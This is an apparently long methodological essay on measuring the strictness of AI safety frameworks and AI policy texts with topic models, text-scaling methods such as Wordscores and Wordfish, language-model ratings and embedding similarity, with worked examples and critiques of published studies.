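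Golpayegani and colleagues studied eight EU documents, including the AI Act, the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and four sets of guidelines or recommendations from an expert group. Eight documents are too few for a topic model, so they split each document into sentences and modelled each document separately. BERTopic produced 227 clusters in total, from 7 for the guidelines on general-purpose models to 70 for the AI Act. About 14% of the clusters were too incoherent to interpret. Two of the researchers independently assigned up to three themes to each remaining cluster, then resolved their differences and ended up with 100 themes. Before the AI Act, the documents emphasised ethical AI, data governance and risk. Afterwards, regulatory enforcement became prominent, while environmental impact and the future of work received less attention.

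To check the method, a legal researcher hand-coded the AI Act and the expert group's ethics guidelines. The team judged that BERTopic matched the hand coding better than LDA did, but gave no agreement score. The legal researcher found 52 themes in the ethics guidelines and 59 in the AI Act, while the team got 27 and 47 from the BERTopic clusters. Some of the difference may come from how finely people divide themes, but without a count of matches, a reader can't tell how much the software missed.

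The same group later extended the work beyond the EU in *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026). They analysed 13 documents, eight from the EU and five from the OECD, the G20, UNESCO, the UN and the Council of Europe. The EU documents yielded 100 topic labels and the others 58, with 26 in common. A legal researcher also hand-coded six of the documents and found 75 concepts, and combining these with the topics gave 157 distinct concepts. If these totals can simply be added up, about 25 of the hand-coded concepts had no matching topic. Two experts labelled the topics by consensus, so again there is no measure of how often they would have agreed independently.

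### Prevalence is not commitment

Topic prevalence can mislead as a measure of commitment. In the 2026 study, Golpayegani and colleagues found that accountability was a core principle for the EU's expert group but became less prevalent in later documents, including the AI Act, as regulatory enforcement, compliance and the division of responsibility among suppliers took its place. Judging by prevalence alone, a reader would conclude that the EU had become less committed to holding developers accountable, when it had in fact moved from voluntary guidelines to a law that lets it fine them.

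Length causes a similar problem. Suppose two companies each publish a 200-sentence framework. The first writes one sentence on halting: "We will stop development if any model crosses this threshold." The second spends twenty sentences discussing how hard it is to decide when to halt and promises nothing. Halting makes up 0.5% of the first framework and 10% of the second.

The usual preparation of a text for LDA can remove the difference between two passages, even when they are equally long. Researchers normally delete stop words, which are very common words such as "the" and "of", because these would otherwise fill every topic. In version 0.18 of scikit-learn, a popular Python package for machine learning, the list in *stop_words.py* includes "will", "may", "must", "should" and "can", as well as "not", "no", "never", "if", "only", "until" and "except". The stop list from Snowball, a project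 that makes tools for processing text, removes fewer modal verbs. The table shows which words remain in four invented sentences after each list is applied.

| Sentence | Left by scikit-learn's list | Left by Snowball's list |
|---|---|---|
| We will not deploy the model unless the safeguards are effective. | deploy, model, unless, safeguards, effective | will, deploy, model, unless, safeguards, effective |
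| We may deploy the model even if the safeguards are not effective. | deploy, model, safeguards, effective | may, deploy, model, even, safeguards, effective |
| We will never release a dangerous model. | release, dangerous, model | will, never, release, dangerous, model |
| We may sometimes release a dangerous model. | release, dangerous, model | may, sometimes, release, dangerous, model |

With scikit-learn's list, the first two sentences differ only by "unless", and the last two become identical. Snowball's list still removes "not" and "if", but it keeps "will", "may" and "must". According to its notes, it keeps these verbs because they are also other words, as in making a will or the month of May, and not because they express duties.

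The scikit-learn list has other odd effects on commitments. It keeps "shall", which is common in legislation, but deletes "must", so a law and a company policy that impose the same duty can end up with different words. It also reduces the EU Code's deadline of "within five business days" to "business days". Nothman, Qin and Yurchak compared 52 English lists in *Stop Word Lists in Free Open-source Software Packages* (2018) and found that most delete "not". They reported that scikit-learn's maintainers could not justify their choice of list and didn't know how its creators had built it. They also criticised the list for including "system", a word that matters in documents about AI systems.

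One remedy is to edit the stop list. The finance-text list in University of Notre Dame's *Stopwords* leaves "will" in the text because it is a strong modal verb. This helps with the sentences in the table, but LDA still ignores word order. "We will test the model and may publish the results" and "We may test the model and will publish the results" contain the same words, so LDA can't distinguish them under any stop list, even though the first obliges the company to test and the second obliges it to publish. Treating phrases such as "will test" as single terms would separate this pair. But LDA would still group terms by which other terms they appear with, and firm verbs appear with every subject in a framework.

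BERTopic avoids part of the problem because the language model embeds whole sentences, including their modals and negations. Golpayegani and colleagues removed stop words only after embedding. But a promise not to deploy a model and a reserved right to deploy it are both about deployment, so they are likely to end up in the same cluster and count equally towards its size. Golpayegani and colleagues also deleted numerals before embedding, which is reasonable for finding subjects but would remove a 20% test threshold or a 30-day deadline, the most precise parts of a commitment.

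A structural topic model that kept modal verbs could come closer to measuring firmness. With the company as a covariate for word use, it might show that one developer uses "will" when discussing halting and another uses "may". But collecting the passages about halting and counting the modal verbs would be simpler.

### Results that depend on the settings

In *Text Preprocessing For Unsupervised Learning*, Denny and Spirling (2018) found that choices about preparing a text have "profound effects" on the results of models that work without labelled examples, such as topic models. They argued that theory is usually too vague to settle these choices. Their software, preText, prepares the same collection in 64 to 128 ways and estimates how sensitive the findings are. Seven yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to delete numbers or stop words, produce the 128 versions. BERTopic needs less preparation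 than LDA, as the German social-science institute GESIS points out in a tutorial, but it has more settings of its own.

The number of topics is another choice without a correct answer. In *Generative AI for Strategic Plan Development* (2025), BERTopic produced 347 topics from US government audit reports. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026), which also uses embeddings, fixed the number at ten per policy area, partly to match the size of its scoring rubric. The choice affects any ranking of topics by prevalence. With ten topics, "safeguards" might rank first at 30% of a framework. With twenty topics and the same text, it might split into security (16%) and misuse (14%), and "testing" could rank first at 20%.

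LDA programs and BERTopic's compression step usually start from random numbers, so running them again with a different seed can give different topics. Fixing the seed lets others reproduce a result but doesn't make it more likely to be true. A better check is to run the model with many seeds and report only the themes that recur. With 128 ways to prepare the text, ten choices for the number of topics, and ten seeds, a researcher has 12,800 possible results and could easily pick a tidy one in good faith.

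These problems are worse in small collections, and the collection of safety frameworks is very small. LDA learns topics from words that recur together across documents, and twelve documents contain few such patterns. Splitting them into sentences, as Golpayegani and colleagues did, gives the software more units to analyze, but it can separate a duty from its condition. It also doesn't add any companies, so a structural topic model that compared American with Chinese developers using 3,000 sentences from twelve frameworks would still be comparing twelve developers. If the model treated the sentences as independent, it would greatly overstate the certainty of its results.

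An analyst then has to name the topics. Given the words "model, deployment, risk, threshold, safeguards", one analyst might write "managing deployment risk" and another "commitment to halt dangerous deployments". Nothing in the list supports the second label over the first, but readers of the study will see only the label. Statistical scores don't show whether a label fits. The youth-policy study, for example, used a coherence score, which measures how strongly a topic's words are associated with one another. In *Reading Tea Leaves* (2009), Jonathan Chang and colleagues slipped an unrelated word into topics' word lists and asked people to spot it. They found that models better at predicting unseen text sometimes produced topics that made less sense to people. Crowdsourced tests like this can catch incoherent topics, but a coherent topic may still have a label that implies a stronger commitment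 than its words support.

### Finding passages and gaps

Topic models are more useful when a person reads the passages they pick out. The 14 strategies Tjondronegoro analysed run to about 800 pages. After Leximancer identified "data" as the central theme, Tjondronegoro took the passages that discussed data in favourable or unfavourable terms and sorted their recommendations by hand. Someone coding safety frameworks could do the same with every passage about halting or outside evaluation, then judge the obligation, trigger and consequence in each. Recall matters more than precision here, because a coder can quickly discard an irrelevant passage but won't see one the software missed. A random sample of the rejected text is therefore worth reading too.

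Topic models can also help show what a framework leaves out. They are better suited to this than to measuring commitment, because a document that never mentions internal audit can't promise one, while a document that discusses it at length may or may not. Stelling and colleagues found that several of the twelve frameworks never mention internal audit, and a topic model might have helped find some of those gaps before anyone started scoring.

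A topic model would not find a gap that all the companies share, because it cannot form a topic without passages that discuss the subject. All twelve companies scored zero on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, so a model of those frameworks alone would probably not reveal that this promise was missing. Adding texts that cover the subject, such as regulations or published standards, would help. Some versions of BERTopic also let the researcher supply seed words for topics of interest.

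A topic's count can also be low even when the document contains the commitment. By default, BERTopic forms a topic only from ten or more passages, and Meta's promise to stop development takes up a sentence or two. The software could put that promise in a broad cluster about risk or leave it among the outliers. Before reporting that a framework doesn't mention halting, a researcher should search it for "halt", "pause", "stop" and "not deploy", and read the matching passages.

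## Scaling methods: placing documents on a line from lax to strict

Since at least the early 2000s, political scientists have estimated where parties stand from the words in their manifestos. Their scaling methods give each document a number that places it on a line, such as left to right. A line from lax to strict would come closer to measuring commitment than a list of topics does. The two best-known methods, Wordscores and Wordfish, both start from word counts. Wordscores requires example documents with known positions. Wordfish does not, but the researcher has to work out afterwards what the line means.

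Three invented frameworks are enough to show how both methods work. The table counts four words in each.

| | "will" | "may" | "weights" | "customer" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework A** | 30 | 10 | 80 | 5 | 125 |
| **Framework B** | 10 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| **Framework C** | 30 | 10 | 5 | 80 | 125 |

A and C use "will" three times as often as "may", and B does the opposite, so by these verbs A and C are equally strict and B is lax. The other two words reflect what the companies do. A comes from a laboratory that worries about theft of its model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), C comes from a company that sells cloud services, and B comes from a company that does some of each.

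### Wordscores

Laver, Benoit and Garry (2003), in *Extracting Policy Positions from Political Texts Using Words as Data*, introduced Wordscores. The researcher chooses some reference texts and gives each a position, perhaps from a survey of experts. The software then works out how strongly each word points to each reference text:

P(r | w) = F(w, r) ÷ [sum of F(w, ·) over all the reference texts]

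Here F(w, r) is the share of text r's words that are w. A word's score is the average of the reference positions, weighted by these probabilities. A new document's score is the average score of its words.

Suppose experts place A at +1, for strict, and B at −1, for lax. "Customer" makes up 4% of A and 25% of B, so someone who comes across the word has a 0.04/0.29, or 14%, chance of reading A. The word's score is 0.14 × 1 + 0.86 × (−1), or −0.72. The same calculation gives 0.32 for "will", −0.65 for "may" and 0.44 for "weights". C's score is therefore

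0.24 × 0.32 + 0.08 × (−0.65) + 0.04 × 0.44 + 0.64 × (−0.72) ≈ −0.42

Wordscores rates C as lax, even though C uses "will" and "may" exactly as often as A. It also rates C below B, whose own words would score only −0.28. This is because "customer" happened to be more common in the lax reference text, and a cloud company uses that word often.

Better reference texts would reduce this problem. Laver and colleagues' one firm rule is that the researcher must be confident of the reference texts' positions. They also recommend texts that span the whole line, contain many different words, and use the same vocabulary in the same context as the documents to be scored. If SB 53 were the strict reference text and a loose company pledge the lax one, the scores would largely reflect whether a document reads like a statute or like company prose. Laver and colleagues avoided using manifestos to score parliamentary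 speeches for the same reason.

Raw scores also bunch together, because most words appear in all the reference texts and so score near the middle. In Laver and colleagues' British test, the reference manifestos ran from 5.35 to 17.21 on the experts' scale, but the raw scores of the new manifestos ran only from 10.22 to 10.74. The researchers stretched the new scores until their standard deviation matched that of the reference texts. This makes the scores easier to compare with expert ratings, but it could mislead someone studying AI frameworks over time, because the stretched scores would look as spread out as the references even if every company had moved to nearly the same position.

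### Wordfish

Slapin and Proksch (2008), in *A Scaling Model for Estimating Time‐Series Party Positions from Texts*, introduced Wordfish and tried it on German parties from 1990 to 2005. The method assumes that the number of times word j occurs in document i follows a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, with mean λ_ij:

log λ_ij = α_i + ψ_j + β_j θ_i

- **α_i** allows for the document's length. It is higher for a document that uses every word more often.
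- **ψ_j** allows for how common the word is in general.
- **β_j** is how strongly the word separates documents, and in which direction.
- **θ_i** is the document's position on the line.

Only the word counts are known at the start. *Wordkrill* (Riesch, 2025) describes the usual way to estimate the other values. The software starts with rough values, holds the word values (ψ and β) fixed and finds the document values (α and θ) that fit best. It standardises the document positions (θ) to mean 0 and variance 1, then holds the document values fixed and re-estimates the word values. It repeats these steps until the estimates barely change.

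For the three invented frameworks, Wordfish gives θ = −1 for A, 0 for B and +1 for C, which puts the two strict frameworks at opposite ends and the lax one between them. This happens because β is −1.39 for "weights", +1.39 for "customer", and 0 for both "will" and "may". With α at 0 for all three frameworks and ψ at log 20 for "customer", the expected count of that word in C is exp(log 20 + 1.39 × 1), or 80, which matches the actual count. The expected count of "will" is 23.3 in every framework, although the actual counts are 30, 10 and 30, so the difference in strictness is left over as noise.

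θ follows the largest systematic difference in word use, whatever that is. Here it is the product line. If the researcher deleted "weights" and "customer" and ran Wordfish again, A and C would share a position of 0.58 and B would be at −1.15. But, as with topic models, counting the modal verbs directly would be simpler.

The direction of the line is arbitrary too, since reversing the signs of all the θ and β values fits the counts equally well. In *austin*, a software package that includes both methods, Lowe calls their assumptions about language "heroic". One is that the documents differ along a single dimension, and another is that words occur independently of each other once a document's position is known.

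Riesch's own method, Wordkrill, relaxes the first assumption by estimating several positions for each document. In the invented example, a second dimension would separate B from A and C. The researcher would still have to decide which dimension, if any, was strictness. Wordkrill also keeps the dimensions roughly uncorrelated, which Riesch warns can distort the results when the real differences are related. Product line and strictness would be related if specialist AI laboratories tended to write the stricter frameworks.

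### How well the methods place political parties

Laver and colleagues used British manifestos from 1992 to score those from 1997. Between the two elections, Labour had moved to the right of the Liberal Democrats on economic policy, and Wordscores detected the shift. Its estimates were 5.0 for the Liberal Democrats, 9.2 for Labour and 17.2 for the Conservatives, compared with 5.8, 10.3 and 15.1 in a survey of 117 experts. After all the scales were converted to common units, Wordscores differed from the experts by an average of 0.13, and hand coding by 0.17.

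Wordscores did worse on economic policy in Ireland, where its average gap was 0.27, compared with 0.11 for hand coding. One likely reason is that the Irish manifestos had grown. Fianna Fáil's went from about 3,800 words to 38,700, and roughly a tenth of the words in the new text had no score. On social policy, however, Wordscores was closer to the experts than hand coding in both countries.

Hjorth, Klemmensen and colleagues ran a larger test in *Computers, coders, and voters* (2015), using 254 manifestos from 33 Danish and German elections. They ranked the parties at each election with Wordscores and again with Wordfish, then compared both rankings with three benchmarks. The table shows the average rank correlations, where 1 means the same order.

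| Yardstick | Wordscores, Denmark | Wordfish, Denmark | Wordscores, Germany | Wordfish, Germany |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Parties' own voters | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hand-coded manifestos | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Wordfish nearly matched Wordscores in Germany and failed in Denmark. The German manifestos averaged about 10,300 words and the Danish ones about 1,200. When Hjorth and colleagues randomly cut the German texts to Danish length, roughly half of the gap between Wordfish's performance in the two countries disappeared. They attribute the other half to German parties' more ideologically charged language.

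*Semantic Scaling* (Burnham, 2023) also cites failures in other settings, including earlier studies in which Wordfish worked poorly on social media posts or legislators' press releases, and one in which Wordscores disagreed with experts about European parties. Burnham adds that text-scaling methods separate American parties less clearly than scores based on roll-call votes do.

### A dozen frameworks

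Safety frameworks are harder to scale than party manifestos, because parties disagree openly and their vocabulary often shows it. Almost all AI companies say they take severe risks seriously, and they share words such as "risk", "safeguards" and "deployment". Because their language shows little disagreement, differences unrelated to strictness can easily determine a document's estimated position, θ.

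House style can affect where a document falls on the line. Anthropic's policy has used the term "AI Safety Levels", while Google DeepMind's uses "Critical Capability Levels". A term that one company repeats on every page and nobody else uses can get a large β whatever it means for strictness. British spelling or a translator's preference for "shall" can have the same effect. A document's date can also affect its position, because frameworks written for SB 53 or the EU Code can borrow words from those texts that older frameworks lack. A researcher who found the 2026 frameworks at one end of the line might conclude that companies had become stricter, when they had only adopted more legal wording.

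Length is a less obvious problem. α_i corrects for it only if the longer framework uses words in the same proportions as the shorter one. A 15,000-word framework probably covers subjects that a 2,000-word one omits, such as how staff can report concerns, and the vocabulary of those subjects could place the two farther apart on the line. If stricter companies also wrote longer frameworks, positions on the line would correlate with strictness partly because of length.

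Twelve documents are also very little data for Wordfish. If they contained 3,000 different words in total, the software would have to estimate about 6,000 values, two for each word (ψ and β). Each pair would be estimated from twelve counts, most of them zero.

The reported margins of error would not reveal any of this. The standard error of a Wordscores estimate is the spread of the document's word scores divided by the square root of the number of scored words. Duplicating a framework's text would therefore cut its standard error by 29% without adding information. The margin narrows as the software averages more words, whether or not those words measure strictness.

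A researcher who wants to try Wordfish anyway should first check the words with the largest β values. If these are mostly company jargon and product names, the line doesn't measure strictness. Scaling only the passages on halting would remove some differences in subject. Comparing successive versions of one company's framework would remove much of the difference in house style, although a complete rewrite could introduce a new style.

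None of these checks can replace an external benchmark, and AI frameworks have no agreed one. Stelling and colleagues' expert scores could serve as one, but they cover much more than binding wording. Using some of them to set up Wordscores would also leave fewer for testing its results. With Anthropic's and Cohere's frameworks as the reference texts, only ten frameworks would remain, and a rank correlation among ten items must reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant at the 5% level.

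No published study seems to have used either method to place safety frameworks, or consultation responses on AI regulation, on a line from lax to strict. *How countries write their AI futures* describes a text-based map of national AI strategies, but the map sorts countries into four archetypes. The map places the United States in a growth-oriented group because of its 2025 Action Plan. The article notes that the country's March 2026 legislative recommendations would appear elsewhere on the map because they serve a different purpose. A document's score on a scale could also reflect its function rather than its author's position.

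Consultation responses would probably be a better place to start than frameworks. A large consultation can attract hundreds of organisations, which answer the same questions at about the same time. Many consultations also include multiple-choice questions about how strict the rules should be, and those answers could be used to check the positions estimated from the written responses.

### Choosing the dimension in advance

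Burnham's Semantic Scaling replaces word counts with statements that the researcher writes. A language model reads each sentence or post and judges whether a given statement about its author follows from it, such as "The author of this text supports Republicans". The software counts how often each author expresses each stance. It then estimates a position from the counts with item response theory, which testing organisations use to estimate ability from exam answers. The chance that any one of author i's texts expresses stance j is

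p_ij = 1 ÷ (1 + exp[−(d_j + a_j θ_i)])

where d_j reflects how common the stance is, a_j how sharply it separates authors, and θ_i the author's position.

Burnham tested Semantic Scaling on 425,028 tweets and newsletter sentences from 433 members of the US Congress. The resulting positions correlated at 0.95 with DW-NOMINATE, a standard scale based on roll-call votes. For 10,000 Twitter users, the method's positions correlated at 0.90 with Tweetscores, which estimates ideology from people's networks on the site. Burnham then took the 100 users on whom the two methods differed most and had a research assistant read 25 political tweets from each. The assistant's labels correlated at 0.75 with Semantic Scaling and at 0.18 with Tweetscores.

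Researchers can choose the statements and still get a scale that doesn't measure what they intended. When Burnham combined all the items, the Squad, a group of left-wing Democrats, scored as more moderate than most observers would expect, because they often criticised their own party's leaders. A scale for AI frameworks could go wrong in a similar way if it counted admissions that safeguards might fail as signs of laxity. A candid company would then look less strict than one that never raised the subject.

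Semantic Scaling would also need to be adapted for frameworks. Burnham counts repeated statements because how often people return to an issue can indicate their ideology. But a company that promises five times to halt development is no more bound than one that promises once, so for frameworks it would make more sense to record only whether each commitment appears. Däubler and Benoit avoid raw words in another way, by applying a variant of Wordfish to categories that people had already coded in party manifestos. A researcher could do the same with coded features of commitments, such as a named actor or a fixed deadline.

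### Rating and comparing with language models

An even simpler method is to give a language model a passage and ask it to rate how strict the passage is from 1 to 9. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (Licht, Sarkar and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with others on three collections of American political texts. People had already compared pairs of texts in each collection, judging fear of immigration in survey answers, negativity in campaign advertisements, and grandstanding in congressional hearings.

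To turn such comparisons into scores, Licht and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model, in which text i beats text j with probability

P(i beats j) = exp(z_i) ÷ [exp(z_i) + exp(z_j)]

If one text's score, z, is one point higher than another's, it should win about 73% of comparisons between the two. The scores from the human comparisons served as the benchmark.

The models' direct ratings tended to cluster on a few numbers, and Llama-3.3-70B gave most of the advertisements either a 1 or an 8. One remedy is to average the nine possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If it gives 8 a probability of 60%, 7 a probability of 30% and 6 a probability of 10%, the weighted rating is 7.5 instead of 8.

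Licht and colleagues also had models compare pairs of texts, in both orders because the order can affect the answer. Finally, they fine-tuned smaller models, training them further on human comparisons. The table shows rank correlations with the human yardstick. Qwen-2.5-72B saw five examples before each task, and DeBERTa is far smaller.

| Method | Immigration fear | Ad negativity | Grandstanding |
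|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-72B, comparing pairs | 0.84 | 0.87 | 0.56 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B, weighted ratings | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on 2,000 pairs | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned on all training pairs | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.78 |

Pairwise comparison beat plain ratings but not ratings weighted by the model's probabilities. Many commercial models don't provide the full probabilities needed for weighting, and for those models pairwise comparison may be the better choice. The models in the study are much weaker than those available in late 2026, so the correlations probably understate what is now possible.

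A high rank correlation can hide large errors in the distances between texts. Llama-3.3-70B put the advertisements in nearly the right order, but even its weighted scores bunched around a few values. Such scores could be acceptable for ranking frameworks, but not for reporting that one company is far stricter than the rest.

None of the three collections concerns commitments, and strictness may be harder to judge than negativity because a passage can depend on a definition or an exemption pages away. But pairwise comparison would take little work to try. Twelve frameworks make only 66 pairs, so qualified people could compare the halting clauses directly and create the missing benchmark. If the judges agreed perfectly on the order, the basic Bradley–Terry model would not produce finite scores, because the score of a clause that always wins can rise without limit. The researcher would then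 need to report the ranking alone or add a limit on the scores.

Language models may also judge a company by its reputation. Wu (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Be a Viable Substitute for Expert Political Surveys*, formed all 7,503 possible pairs of 123 US federal agencies and asked three models which agency in each pair people perceive as more liberal. The models were given only the agencies' names, yet the resulting scores correlated at 0.80 to 0.90 with an earlier survey of federal executives. Relying on reputation suited Wu's aim of measuring perceptions, but it is a source of error when measuring a framework's wording, since a model could rank Anthropic above xAI without using the text.

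Researchers should therefore remove company and product names before asking a model to compare documents, though it may still recognise a well-known framework from its jargon. They can check for this by asking the model to rank the companies by name alone. If that ranking is much the same as the one based on the texts, they have little evidence that the model is measuring the wording. They could also change "will" to "may" in a clause of one company's document and see whether the company moves toward the lax end of the line.

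## Embedding comparisons: measuring how alike two texts are

A researcher who already has a good example of a strict commitment could measure how closely each framework resembles it. A program turns both texts into embeddings and computes a similarity score. The texts don't need to share any words, so "halt deployment" can match "withhold the model from release". Researchers have used this method to compare AI laws with lists of policy goals and with theories of ethics. But two passages on the same subject tend to score highly even if they promise opposite things.

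### From a passage to a score

An embedding model splits a passage into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and gives each token a list of numbers. It then adjusts each list to reflect the surrounding tokens, so "weights" gets different numbers in a passage about model theft than in one about a gym. Finally, it combines the lists into one for the whole passage, often by averaging them. Developers train such models on pairs of texts so that related texts get more similar lists than unrelated ones.

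The usual score is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

Here |a| is the length of a, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. For the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is (12 + 12) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. A cosine of 1 means the embeddings point in the same direction, and 0 means they are at right angles. Swapping a and b gives the same result, so a cosine can't show which of two clauses is stricter.

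The same similarity score also means different things in different models. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) examined sentence pairs that people had rated between 0 and 0.2 for similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. Most models scored these pairs between 0.2 and 0.8, and one family scored them between 0.6 and 1.

### Scoring a whole document

A framework contains hundreds of sentences, and a single embedding of the whole text would blur them together. Researchers therefore embed smaller passages and combine the results. They can average each text's passage embeddings into a centroid and compare the centroids, average the cosine similarities of all passage pairs, or keep only the best match.

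Suppose a criterion has the embedding (1, 0), and three invented frameworks have four passages each. Framework A has one passage at (1, 0) and three at (0, 1), so it covers the criterion once. All four of B's passages are at (0.6, 0.8). C has two passages at (0.28, 0.96) and two at (0.28, −0.96), none close to the criterion.

| | Best match | Mean of all pairs | Centroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Framework A** | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.32 |
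| **Framework B** | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| **Framework C** | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1.00 |

Each method ranks a different framework first. C's centroid is (0.28, 0), which points in exactly the same direction as the criterion because its passages' differences cancel out. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers and won't cancel so exactly, but averaging can still hide what individual passages contain.

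Scoring a document by its best-matching passage is the most sensible choice for finding commitments, since a promise to halt development may take only one sentence. But this gives long documents more chances to score highly, and a passing mention can count as much as a chapter.

In *Semantic Alignment Between Normative Theories of Ethics*, Albayrakoglu and Aydin (2026) compared the EU AI Act with encyclopedia descriptions of deontological ethics (based on duties), consequentialism (which judges actions by their results) and virtue ethics (about character). They used eight small embedding models and combined sentences by centroid, by mean pairwise similarity, and in blocks of three, five or ten sentences. Deontological ethics was closest to the Act in every model and under every method. Consequentialism came second when they compared whole documents, but whether it ranked above virtue ethics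 depended on how finely they divided the text.

The first-place result holds across methods, but its meaning is less clear. Laws and descriptions of deontological ethics both contain language about duties, rights and prohibitions, so a regulation on fishing quotas might look deontological too. Comparing the ethical theories with an unrelated law would help show whether the result is specific to the AI Act.

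### Ninety-one policies and thirty-one criteria

In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Paulo Carvão and three colleagues at Harvard used embeddings to measure how strongly AI policies relate to five goals. With advice from experts, they chose 91 "model policies" and assigned each to one goal: 28 to industrial policy, 20 to safety, 19 to national security, 14 to civil and human rights, and 10 to antitrust. The policies, most of them American, included bills, executive orders and sections of the US AI Action Plan.

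The researchers removed legal stop words, which can delete words that create duties, and cut the texts into 1,854 chunks of 200 words, with an overlap of 50 words. They also wrote definitions of 31 criteria, such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection. A policy's score on a criterion was the cosine similarity between the definition and the policy's best-matching chunk, on a scale of 0 to 100. Its score for a goal was a weighted average of its scores on that goal's criteria. California's SB 53, for example, scored from 47.67 on third-party audits to 62.73 on incident reporting. Its safety score was 55.28, with testing weighted at 25% and the other six safety criteria at 10% or 15% each.

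Most scores on individual criteria fell between 40 and 65. Carvão and colleagues report that 73 of the 91 policies scored highest on their assigned goal, but their published scores give a count of 69. The 20 safety policies did worst. Only nine scored highest on safety, and on average the group scored 54.7 on national security and 53.3 on safety.

Carvão and colleagues see this as real overlap between policy goals. Both sets of criteria include cybersecurity, and protecting AI systems from attack serves both goals. The individual scores partly support this view. Seven of the eleven safety policies that scored higher on another goal are sections of the AI Action Plan, on subjects like high-security data centres and the cyber defence of infrastructure. Without those seven, the remaining policies average 55.2 on safety and 53.8 on national security.

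The rival explanation is that the scores distinguish poorly between goals. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust law of 1890, scored 41.15 on antitrust and 40.71 on national security, which it doesn't address. Colorado's AI Act, which mainly concerns discrimination by algorithms, scored 53.83 on antitrust, higher than the Sherman Act or the Clayton Act, the two best-known American antitrust laws. Overlapping goals can't explain this. A likelier reason is that the antitrust criteria describe competition in AI markets, so any modern AI law resembles them more than these older statutes do.

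Both explanations can be partly right, and Carvão and colleagues acknowledge that embedding models can compress scores into a narrow range. But the lack of extreme scores isn't evidence of overlap unless the measure has been shown to separate subjects that don't overlap, a property known as discriminant validity. Scoring some unrelated laws would provide a baseline. If a fishing regulation scored 38 on safety, a score of 45 would be much weaker evidence of overlap.

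Some of the published figures also need checking. SB 53 appears twice among the 91 policies, with safety scores of 55.28 and 43.87, perhaps because the two entries cover different parts of the law. Two bills and an export rule have the same scores on all six national security criteria, but their overall national security scores differ.

### The check against AGORA

To see whether the method worked on other documents, Carvão and colleagues scored 883 texts from AGORA, an archive run by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. AGORA's staff tag documents by subject, and 29 of the 78 tags correspond to one of the five goals. The researchers spot-checked their classifications against these tags but did not report how often the two agreed.

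They also classified the documents with two language models, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. All three methods assigned similar numbers of documents to antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy, but their counts diverged on safety and national security. Similar totals are weak evidence of agreement, because two methods could each assign 100 documents to antitrust without choosing the same ones. The sample excluded private companies' documents, so the study didn't test the method on safety frameworks.

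### Topic or legal force

Carvão and colleagues say their scores measure "semantic topical presence rather than legal operative force". The method doesn't distinguish a provision that requires something from one that restricts it or grants an exemption. SB 53, for example, scored 47.67 on third-party audits even though legislators had dropped the bill's requirement for independent audits, so the score doesn't mean that the law imposes about half of an ideal audit duty.

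The researchers also asked six commercial language models to score policies on the same criteria. These are the results for SB 53.

| | Antitrust | Industrial policy | National security | Civil and human rights | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Embeddings** | 48.4 | 49.3 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 55.3 |
| **GPT-5.2** | 0 | 15.5 | 8.3 | 18.0 | 62.8 |
| **Claude Sonnet 4.5** | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 60.8 |
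| **Gemini 3 Pro** | 0 | 22.5 | 11.3 | 12.5 | 78.8 |
| **Grok 4.1 Thinking** | 0 | 6.3 | 0 | 10.0 | 67.5 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2 Thinking** | 0 | 23.8 | 0 | 10.0 | 50.0 |
| **Kimi K2.5** | 16.3 | 23.8 | 3.8 | 21.3 | 57.5 |

Carvão and colleagues argue that the language models concentrate on a policy's main theme and miss its secondary ones. Their example is the EU's Digital Markets Act, which scored 39 on industrial policy with embeddings and no more than about 4 with any of the language models. They say the embeddings picked up the act's provisions on data access and interoperability. But the Sherman Act scored 36 on industrial policy, so very little of that 39 can reflect anything specific to the Digital Markets Act.

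The two methods also measured different things. The prompt defined a score of 25 as a "weak/symbolic mention" and 100 as a central focus with enforceable mandates, so the language models' scores partly reflected strength. It also limited each document to 35,000 characters, which would cut off much of a law as long as the Digital Markets Act. The language models' scores can't be treated as ground truth, since they differed by nearly 30 points on SB 53's safety score. But all six models gave Colorado's AI Act a 0 on antitrust, which is much more plausible than 53.83.

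A better embedding model might help a little. The researchers chose Tencent's KaLM because it led a popular benchmark in January 2026. In a later ranking of 36 models in *The Embedder's Dilemma* (2026), a KaLM model of the same size came seventh with 74.8 points, compared with 77.2 for the best embedding model. Both rankings average performance on tasks such as retrieval and clustering, where success usually depends on matching texts by topic.

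### Comparing one aspect at a time

Specifying which aspect of the texts to compare might also help. Two frameworks might be alike in how they test models but very different in what happens after a failed test, and a single score can't show both. People have trouble with such general comparisons too. Hossain, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *The Critical Role of Aspects in Measuring Document Similarity*, had two annotators judge how similar pairs of documents were. Their agreement on Cohen's kappa, another measure that corrects for chance, was 0.91 when the task named an aspect and 0.50 when it didn't.

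Cosine similarity between embeddings of whole documents poorly predicted how similar the documents were on a named aspect, with correlations of 0.21 to 0.24. Comparing only the sentences about that aspect, which a language model first extracted from both documents, raised the correlation to as high as 0.60. The choice of embedding model made little difference.

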